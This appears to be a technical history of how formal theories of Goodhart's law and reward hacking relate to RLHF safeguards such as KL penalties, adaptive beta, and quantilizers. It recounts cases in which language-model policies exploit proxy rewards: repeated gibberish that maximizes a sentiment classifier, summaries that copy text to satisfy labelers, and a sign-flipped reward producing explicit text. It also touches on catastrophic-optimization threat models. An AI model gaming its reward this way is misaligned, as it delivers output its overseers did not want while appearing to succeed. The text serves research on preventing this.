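# How Far Formal Theories of Goodhart's Law and Reward Hacking Have Shaped RLHF Design

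## Proxy rewards, RLHF and what would count as influence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on human judgments of their output. People compare responses, a second network learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with that network. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The network's score is an imperfect measure of what the designers want, and optimizing it heavily can make the results worse, so developers limit the optimization in several ways. A theoretical literature offers definitions and theorems about Goodhart's law and reward hacking (the exploitation of faults in a reward). How much the theorems influenced those limits is a historical question, and deciding what evidence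 would answer it takes some care.

### The pipeline and its proxy

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are the usual example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained them from the language model GPT-3 in three steps, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

1. Labelers, from a team of about 40 contractors, wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
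2. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifted the model toward higher-scoring answers.

The policy is the model being trained. The reference policy is the copy that developers measure the policy's drift from, which here is the model fine-tuned on demonstrations.

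The reward model learns from pairs. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only differences between scores carry meaning. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent chance that a labeler picks the higher-scoring response.

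This score is a proxy for two reasons. The first is that the reward model copies the labelers imperfectly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which had earlier applied the same method to summaries of Reddit posts, attributes this to the model's limited capacity and the small, narrow set of comparisons it learns from. The paper also found that the reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. When labelers improved a summary with an edit that shortened it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, while the largest reward model tested preferred it only 62.6 percent of the time.

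The other reason is that labelers' judgments are themselves a proxy. Ouyang and colleagues describe their procedure as fitting the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not human values more broadly. They also acknowledge that they instructed labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because that is "what we really care about". Even a reward model that reproduced the training labels perfectly would therefore have reflected the training priorities rather than those used in the final evaluations.

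### Goodhart's law, and why overoptimization is not quite overfitting

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a pattern found in past data is liable to collapse once policymakers rely on it "for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from 1990s writing about accountability and university audits. Neither adage specifies the conditions under which the collapse happens or how much pressure causes it.

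In RLHF, the corresponding failure is overoptimization, which means training on the proxy past the point where the true reward begins to fall. Stiennon and colleagues produced it deliberately by optimizing a range of policies against one reward model to different degrees. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

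The caption for this result uses the word "overfits", but overfitting and overoptimization are different and easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out examples of the same task, as scored by the same measure. Overoptimization involves two measures, the proxy score and user satisfaction. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course that the proxy score improves even on validation data, while user satisfaction diverges from it. A developer who checks the reward model's score on fresh prompts will therefore see nothing wrong.

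That distinction is clearer for the policy than for the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, attribute most of the eventual decline to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which is a failure to generalize in the reward model rather than the policy. They also treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. This overlap makes influence harder to establish, because early stopping and ensembles were ordinary remedies for overfitting long before RLHF. A developer could have adopted either without any theory of Goodhart's law in mind.

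### KL divergence and the penalized objective

Limiting how far a policy drifts requires a measure of drift. The standard one is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of the trained policy $\pi$ from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each with probability 0.5, and the trained policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Swapping the two policies gives 0.511 nats. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that practitioners call it "KL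 distance". The divergence grows most when training shifts probability onto responses that the reference policy rarely produces. If A had started with a probability of 0.001, moving all the probability onto it would give a divergence of 6.9 nats.

A real model has far too many possible responses to sum over. Developers sample responses from the policy and average the difference between the two log-probabilities, usually token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent text, gives both this estimate and the objective in the form now common:

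$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient beta sets the price of drift. In the two-response example, let the reward model score A at 1 and B at 0:

| Probability of A | Expected proxy reward | KL (nats) | Objective, beta = 1 | Objective, beta = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
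| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The best policy gives A only 73 percent of the time at beta = 1, but more than 99.99 percent of the time at beta = 0.1. Lambert derives the general solution, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose that people actually prefer B. Every number in the table stays the same, because the objective doesn't include the true reward. The penalty limits how far the policy follows the reward model, whether or not the reward model is right. The algebra doesn't determine beta, so a developer has to get it from a theorem about reward errors, from a measured curve, or by trying several values and keeping the one that works. Ouyang and colleagues say they use the penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model" and cite no formal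 result for it. The penalty predates their paper and is still used in ordinary RLHF, though Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that many recent recipes built on verifiable rewards (unit tests, known answers) leave it out.

### Four safeguards and four grades of influence

The KL penalty, one of four common safeguards, reduces the reward as the policy drifts from the reference policy. Early stopping ends training, or goes back to an earlier checkpoint, before the true reward has fallen far. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines their scores, often pessimistically, so that exploiting one model's errors raises the combined score less. An optimization budget limits optimization to a chosen KL divergence, number of training steps or number of samples.

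The cap on samples applies to best-of-n, which needs no reinforcement learning. The developer draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

Before asking whether theory shaped any of these, one has to separate three things that authors cite under Goodhart's name. Gao and colleagues have all three in one paper. They open with the adage. They then report measurements, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward and its score first rises and then falls as training on a smaller proxy continues. And they prove a small theorem. Let the proxy equal the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Then, for a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$, the expected true reward is

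$$\mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. Under these assumptions the true reward never falls as the proxy rises, so the theorem on its own rules out the decline measured in the same paper. The paper concludes that the noise must break the assumptions or that some other mechanism is at work. A later paper that cites it "on Goodhart's law" could be referring to the adage, the curve or the formula, and only the formula is a formal result.

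OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives an exact expression for the KL divergence of best-of-n, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, valid when no two responses tie. It also reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. The expression is derived mathematically, but it measures how much optimization has taken place, not how much is safe. The 10-nat figure comes from experiments, so a team that adopted it as a limit would have a good empirical reason but would not be using theory to guide its design.

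A formal result, once identified as such, can bear on a design choice to four degrees:

1. Authors mention it in their related work. Gao and colleagues cite the unhackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues (2022), on when a proxy leaves no room for reward hacking, in a list of theoretical models, and none of their experimental choices rests on it.
2. Authors offer it as a reason for a choice they made.
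3. Authors use it to fix the form of the choice or a number in it, for example by computing beta from a bound on the reward model's error.
4. Developers carry the resulting choice into the recipe of a model that they release.

The fourth grade of influence requires a documented link to the formal result. If a theorem favors KL penalties, a released model's use of one is not, alone, evidence that the theorem influenced its design.

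Two checks accompany the grades. The first is whether the practice was in use before anyone proved the result. If it was, the result is a later explanation and cannot account for the adoption, though it may still have changed a coefficient afterwards or helped keep the practice in use. The second is whether a different source is documented. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, cite earlier work on dialogue systems when they introduce their KL term, so the documented source is that work rather than a theorem about Goodhart's law.

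This assessment relies on citations, which can mislead. Authors cite work that did not influence them because a related-work section is expected to be complete. They can also cite a theorem to justify a decision they had already made after a few trial runs. A mention therefore ranks as the weakest evidence of influence, and even a stated reason deserves some suspicion when the decision predates the cited work.

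A missing citation is only weak evidence against influence, because laboratories do not publish everything they know. Gao and colleagues remark in a footnote that one of their results contradicts "some other internal findings", which they do not describe. When OpenAI explained in May 2025 how an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, Lambert called the account "unusually candid", which suggests that outsiders normally learn less. Researchers can also apply what they learn in one project to the next without citing it. John Schulman and Jacob Hilton co-wrote both the InstructGPT paper and the overoptimization measurements that followed it a few months later, and could have brought whatever they had worked out about proxies in between to the next training run. A missing citation is stronger evidence when researchers explain a design choice and give a different reason for it.

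## Where the KL penalty came from, 2016 to 2022

The researchers who brought the KL penalty into language-model training named the work they took it from and gave reasons for using it, though those reasons changed over time. Their citations lead from InstructGPT back through two earlier OpenAI papers to a system for composing melodies, and from there to control theory.

### Melodies, molecules and KL control

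*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017; first version circulated in late 2016) started with a network that had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. The melodies it generated wandered and constantly repeated notes. Reinforcement learning with rewards for musical structure could correct this, but would also overwrite what the network had learned from the songs.

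Their solution came from KL control, a branch of stochastic optimal control (the mathematics of steering systems that behave partly at random). In KL control an agent maximizes its reward while paying for any deviation from a prior policy. Jaques and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original network as the prior $p$ and trained a new policy $q$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(\tau)]/c - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

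where $\tau$ is a whole sequence. Multiplying by $c$ gives the RLHF objective, with $c$ in the place of beta. Because the network chooses one note at a time, the probability of a melody is a product over notes and its logarithm is a sum, so the objective splits into a payment at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)/c + \log p(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the melody so far, $a_t$ is the next note, and $\pi$ is the new policy's choice of note. The average of the last term is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices.

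In a one-note example, the prior plays C 80 percent of the time and D 20 percent, the reward is 1 for D and 0 for C, and $c$ is 0.5. Without the last term, C is worth ln 0.8 = −0.22 and D is worth 2 + ln 0.2 = 0.39, so the best policy always plays D. With the last term, the best policy multiplies each prior probability by $\exp(r/c)$ and rescales, so it plays D 65 percent of the time. In longer melodies, a note's value also includes the value of what can follow it. The derivation computes this with a recursion that uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials instead of the usual maximum over next notes.

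Jaques and colleagues wanted a KL penalty to preserve what the network had learned from data and to keep its output varied. They also wrote that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", which is the proxy problem. For that claim they cited two papers on automatic scoring, one about image captions and the other about dialogue systems. They took the mathematics from control theory, where it had been used for other purposes. Ψ-learning kept each new policy close to the previous one to make updates cautious, and G-learning penalized departures from a uniform policy to counter overestimated values.

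The music experiment rewarded melodies for following rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63.3 percent to almost zero. In a listening study with 192 ratings, people preferred all three versions of the method to the original network. Two versions used the full KL objective, but the better-liked of them was not rated significantly differently from the third, a simpler version without the entropy term. The study did not include a model trained on the rules alone, so we can't tell from it whether the prior protected the melodies from a flawed reward. The only result for a rules-only model is that the original network assigned its notes about the same probability as random ones.

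The molecule experiment is more instructive about faulty rewards. Jaques and colleagues trained a network that wrote molecules as strings of characters, rewarding validity, ease of synthesis and resemblance to drugs. They found that the model could exploit the reward by repeating "N" or writing a long run of carbon atoms, so they added penalties by hand for strings shorter than any in the training data and for carbon runs longer than any in it. Even with these penalties and the prior, the final model favored simple, carbon-heavy molecules. The share of valid strings rose from 30.3 percent for the original network to 35.8 percent, but one drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues attributed the preference for carbon partly to the high probability the original network already gave it. A KL penalty only weakly discourages an exploit that the reference policy often produces.

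### Three purposes in 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, with a reward model that they fitted to human choices. They trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They credited the penalty to *Sequence Tutor* and to a 2019 paper on dialogue, also led by Jaques. (The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits only the dialogue paper with the idea of regularizing toward a copy of the initial model, but the melody system already had one.)

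"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) gives three purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model. In the style tasks, it also keeps the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers were asked to judge only style. The paper cites no work for any of these purposes.

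They did publish what happened without the penalty. The reward was the score of a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which rated how positive a text sounded. The model answered unrelated story openings with nearly the same string, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier's average score was about +8.0 in log odds, or 99.97 percent positive. Ziegler and colleagues then tried an entropy bonus without the penalty. The gibberish changed, but the average score stayed the same. This result bears on the list of purposes because it means that encouraging variety was not enough, and the policy had to stay near natural language.

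Two episodes in the same project showed that keeping a model close to natural language has limits as a safeguard. In one, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while training still held the model close to ordinary text. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model learned to write only those, however innocent the opening. The researchers discovered this only when training had finished.

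Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarization models became "smart copiers". The main models copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles, and labelers preferred their summaries to the human-written references 96 and 84 percent of the time, respectively. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The KL penalty, which was applied throughout training, can restrain a policy that exploits the reward model's errors far from the reward model's training data, but here the problem was in the labels.

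### The adaptive controller

Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that runs with the same beta but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted beta as training went on:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}}\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \mathrm{clip}\big(D/D^* - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\big).$$

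Here $D$ is the policy's current KL divergence, $D^*$ is the target, and the clip function caps values at the stated limits. Suppose the target is 6 nats, the policy has drifted to 9 and beta is 0.100. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2. Beta becomes 0.100 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.102, which slightly increases the penalty on drift at the next step. If the policy were at 5.4 nats instead, the error would be −0.1 and beta would fall to 0.099. No single step can change beta by more than 2 percent, so doubling it takes about 35 steps.

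Ziegler and colleagues adjusted beta, the weight on the KL penalty, with a proportional controller, a standard device from control engineering. They said its purpose was to make experiments comparable. The KL targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. For summaries they fixed beta instead, at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit. They gave no derivation for any of these numbers. With the controller, researchers have to guess how much drift to allow instead of how heavily to penalize it.

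### From three purposes to one

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the earlier one, gave two purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which deters the policy from settling on a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on. They no longer listed coherence, which had applied only to the style tasks. For the penalty, they cited only the 2019 dialogue paper. Both main runs used a beta of 0.05, which they reported in an appendix without deriving it.

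The same team measured overoptimization by varying beta, so they certainly knew about the proxy problem. The precedents they cited for it were also experimental. In earlier work, heavily optimizing ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, had also failed to improve quality, and learned rewards for robots had shown similar behavior.

Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, kept only one purpose for the KL penalty, which was to mitigate overoptimization. They described their reinforcement learning step as following Stiennon and colleagues, but made an addition based on their own experiments. Training had made the model worse at some standard language tasks, including reading comprehension. The simple remedy was to raise beta, the penalty's coefficient, on the assumption that a model held closer to its starting point would forget less. When they tried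 this, the reward fell significantly, and performance on their two reading-comprehension tests never fully recovered. Measuring drift from the original GPT-3 instead of the fine-tuned model gave similar results. They adopted a method that worked better, mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the training.

They also wrote in their discussion that alignment research "has historically been rather abstract", citing a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues as an example of its theoretical results. They described their own approach as iterative, with empirical feedback on what works.

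### The formal work they could have cited

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a formal method for limiting optimization. It starts from a base distribution over actions that people regard as reasonably safe, ranks the actions by the proxy, and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution (the top tenth if $q$ = 0.1).

The guarantee follows from simple counting. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. So for any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to measure,

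$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{cost}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\text{cost}].$$

If a disastrous response has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, then at $q$ = 0.1 its probability can rise to at most 1 in 1,000, however high its proxy score. Best-of-n has the same property, with n in place of $1/q$.

The KL penalty has no such cap. If the same response has a proxy reward of 1, every other response has a reward of 0, and beta is 0.1, the penalized optimum multiplies the response's weight by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. After rescaling, its probability is 69 percent. The penalty applies to the average drift, so a high enough proxy reward can still justify a very large increase in one response's probability.

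Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) modeled agents whose observed rewards are sometimes corrupt, and found that, under certain assumptions, randomizing roughly as Taylor proposed can limit the damage. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) sorted failures under Goodhart's law into four kinds. One, extremal Goodhart, occurs when optimization leads to unusual situations where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.

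Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 OpenAI paper cites any of the three works, though both cite *Sequence Tutor* and the dialogue paper. *Sequence Tutor* doesn't cite them either, but only Taylor's was available when its first version circulated. InstructGPT's passage on the penalty cites none of the three.

The OpenAI teams named KL control as their source, and they used the same kind of penalty, an average logarithmic one. Taylor's theorem would have given them reason to cap how much more likely any response could become. The form of the safeguard therefore did come from theory, and it reached released models through a documented chain of citations, but that theory was not about Goodhart's law.

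### The optimal policy, and penalized training as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, offered a formal reason for the penalty after it had become routine. Their argument depends on the exact solution of the penalized objective, which takes only a few lines to derive. For a fixed prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

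Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Now put this into the objective. The reference policy cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on the trained policy, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence on the right. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

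The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, in which a prior times a likelihood, rescaled, gives a posterior. The reference policy is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood. Suppose the reference policy gives response A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the chance of being inoffensive is 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. If the reward is the logarithm of that chance and beta is 1, the products are 0.18 and 0.09, so the optimal policy gives A two thirds of the time and B one third. Sampling from the reference policy and keeping only the inoffensive responses would give the same probabilities. A neural network may not be able to represent this posterior exactly, so it is trained toward the closest policy it can represent, which statisticians call variational inference.

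On this reading, the KL penalty is there because a language model should produce a distribution of texts. Under reward maximization alone, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues say this collapse is a separate problem from a misspecified reward, since it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They discuss flawed reward models only in their limitations section.

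Korbak and colleagues' account supports the entropy purpose of 2019 much better than the valid-range purpose, because if the reward model wrongly favors gibberish, Bayesian updating shifts the posterior toward gibberish. They concede that their view gives little help in choosing settings such as beta, and that it doesn't yet explain why other researchers found that reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

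The Bayesian explanation was applied to RLHF after the KL penalty was already in use. Korbak and colleagues cite InstructGPT as an existing example of the method. Ziegler and colleagues had published the closed-form solution in 2019 and used it to estimate the highest reward available at each KL divergence, as a check on how well their training algorithm was doing. The link to inference is older still, since two of the control-theory papers behind *Sequence Tutor*, both from 2012, have "inference" in their titles. The Bayesian account was therefore available from the start, but the OpenAI teams adopted the penalty without it.

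That may be part of what Korbak and colleagues meant when they wrote in their introduction that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood". The remark may be a little exaggerated, since they were offering an explanation and had an interest in saying that people needed one, and Ziegler and colleagues had already published three reasons for the penalty. Still, they were specialists writing at the time, and their remark fits the way use of the penalty spread, which was mostly by precedent.

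### Goodhart's law in informal terms

The 2019 aim of keeping the policy within the reward model's valid range is essentially a guard against extremal Goodhart, though without the name. A reward model is accurate near the texts that labelers compared. Optimization moves the policy toward other texts, where a high score means little, so the designer limits the movement. Ziegler and colleagues elsewhere in the paper called this distributional shift, meaning that the reward model has to score texts unlike those it learned from, and their remedy there was to keep collecting labels on the current policy's output.

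Some of the researchers knew the argument under Goodhart's name. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both the 2019 and the 2020 papers, had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which discusses Goodhart's law as a source of reward hacking. Neither later paper cites it. Goodhart's law may well have shaped their thinking, but the reasons they published are also compatible with an everyday concern in machine learning about distributional shift, where models become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

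Ziegler and colleagues didn't support the 2019 version with a theorem. They didn't define the valid range, show that KL divergence tracks departure from it, or bound the loss of true reward at a given divergence.

Preventing the exploitation of reward-model errors has nonetheless outlasted the other reasons given for the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this reason, though many recipes have dropped the penalty since 2025. *RLHF Deciphered* gives it too and cites Korbak and colleagues for the theory, but their result concerns distribution collapse and would hold even for a perfect reward. When Gao and colleagues tested the penalty later in 2022, it did not improve the gold reward model's score at a given KL divergence.

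## The unhackability theorem and what it is cited for

By 2022, language-model researchers had been using the KL penalty for three years without a formal definition of the reward hacking it was supposed to prevent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which almost no imperfect proxy is safe to optimize.

### The definition and the theorem

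Write $J$ for a policy's expected true reward and $\hat J$ for its expected proxy reward. The proxy is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$\hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. A pair counts even if training would never move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. Skalse and colleagues made no assumption about the path of training, because deep reinforcement learning is hard to predict.

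A proxy is unhackable if it is constant, and so ranks all policies equally, or if it orders them exactly as the true reward does. The main theorem is that no other proxy is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies. The same holds for any set of policies with some "volume", meaning that it contains a small region in which every probability can vary freely. Keeping only the policies that score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't help, since that set has volume too.

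Under the theorem, a proxy reward can rank every response correctly and still be hackable. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and proxy rewards of 3, 1 and 0.

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 3 | 3 |
| Always B | 1 | 2 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| A or C, half the time each | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both rewards are higher for A than for B, and higher for B than for C. But switching from a policy that always gives B to one that gives A and C equally often raises the proxy reward by half a point on average and lowers the true reward by the same amount.

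This happens because a policy's expected reward is linear in its probabilities, being the sum of the responses' rewards weighted by how likely each response is. Unless the proxy is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant, some small shift in the probabilities raises the expected value of one reward and lowers that of the other (leaving aside constant rewards). So the proxy has to get the relative gaps between responses right as well as their order. B lies two thirds of the way from C to A on the true reward, but only one third of the way on the proxy. Any mixture that gives A with a probability between those two fractions, and C otherwise, therefore beats B on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. Raising B's proxy reward to 2 would remove the problem.

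For tasks with many steps, Skalse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to visit counts, the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take each action in each state. RLHF can be described more simply, with the prompt as the only state and the whole response as the only action, so the visit counts are the response probabilities. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this description common in the field.

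Finite sets of policies are an exception. If the policy had to choose A, B or C outright, it couldn't use the mixture, and the proxy in the table would be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, every true reward has a non-constant, unhackable proxy that doesn't order the policies exactly as the true reward does. Here, one such proxy gives A, B and C rewards of 3, 0 and 0, which ties B and C but doesn't reverse their order.

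Finding such a proxy can still be tricky. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any selection of three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because it would then prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. The exception doesn't cover a language model in RLHF, because the model samples its responses and can vary their probabilities continuously.

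### How much of this applies to RLHF

The theorem also applies under a KL limit, because the policies within any positive KL divergence of the reference policy form a set with volume. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probabilities, moving a little probability from B to A and C in equal parts raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, however small the move. A tight limit keeps the possible loss of true reward small, but it doesn't make the proxy unhackable.

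However, a hackable proxy may never cause hacking, as Skalse and colleagues stress. In the same example, the equal-probability policy has an expected true reward of 1.67. The exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective at beta = 1 gives A 84 percent of the time and has an expected true reward of 2.76. Lowering beta moves the optimum further toward A, which is the best response under both the proxy and the true reward.

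This is true of any proxy that ranks all the responses to a prompt correctly. As $1/\beta$ increases, the expected true reward at the exact optimum changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under the current policy. That covariance can't be negative when the two rewards rank the responses identically. In real training, however, one network serves every prompt and may produce worse responses to one prompt in exchange for a higher score on another. Errors in the size of the proxy's reward gaps could then reduce the true reward, even if its rankings are correct.

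The reward models used in RLHF also misrank responses, which is a more basic fault. Stiennon and colleagues documented this in 2020 with summaries that labelers had shortened. A proxy that misranks a single pair is hackable by definition, without the theorem, which shows that even a proxy that ranks perfectly can be hackable.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and the true reward alike, so a proxy can count as hackable because it scores excellent behavior badly. Their example is an agent that learns to wash dishes and is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later work could ignore small losses or weight each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it.

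*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a standard guarantee that tolerates small errors. If the proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for every available policy, the policy that is best on the proxy has a true value at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best available. In the three-response example, $\varepsilon$ is 1, so the loss can't exceed 2 (it is actually zero). The condition is difficult to establish for every policy because a reward model's test-set error covers only ordinary responses.

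### Proxies that leave something out

Hackability concerns whether harm is possible, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that harm is certain under stronger assumptions. In their model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. More of any attribute is always better, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The proxy function stays fixed, and the optimizer eventually raises its value as high as possible.

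The result follows from two further conditions. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to states that are impossible or bad, which the paper expresses as compactness. This holds, for example, when each attribute yields diminishing returns on the resources it uses (with some technical restrictions). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimization ends with the person's utility below any chosen level, whichever attributes the designer put in the proxy.

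Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If every attribute starts at 5, utility is 20. Maximizing only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, so utility falls to 14.1. In their simulation, which started with high diversity and well-being, utility rose before it fell. Gao and colleagues later measured a similar curve in language models.

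Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend keeping the omitted attributes at their current values, letting the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, or both. In their model, doing both leads to the best possible state. Replacing the proxy works on its own only if the optimizer wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the optimizer can waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

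The KL penalty and the collection of fresh labels in RLHF roughly correspond to the two remedies, although the penalty doesn't protect any particular quality that the labelers overlooked. Ziegler and colleagues used both in 2019, so neither practice came from this paper.

### Very large outcome spaces

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. They compare two kinds of ignorance: a robot with an untrained policy falls over and does little harm, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world to get it. They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold between these two baselines.

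Their main theorem is a lower bound on the information that the proxy $\hat r$ carries about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

$V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, and $v$ is slightly above the average result of maximizing an arbitrary reward. Bern denotes a coin flip with the given probability, and $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. If, for example, $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the divergence is 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A label on a pair of responses carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

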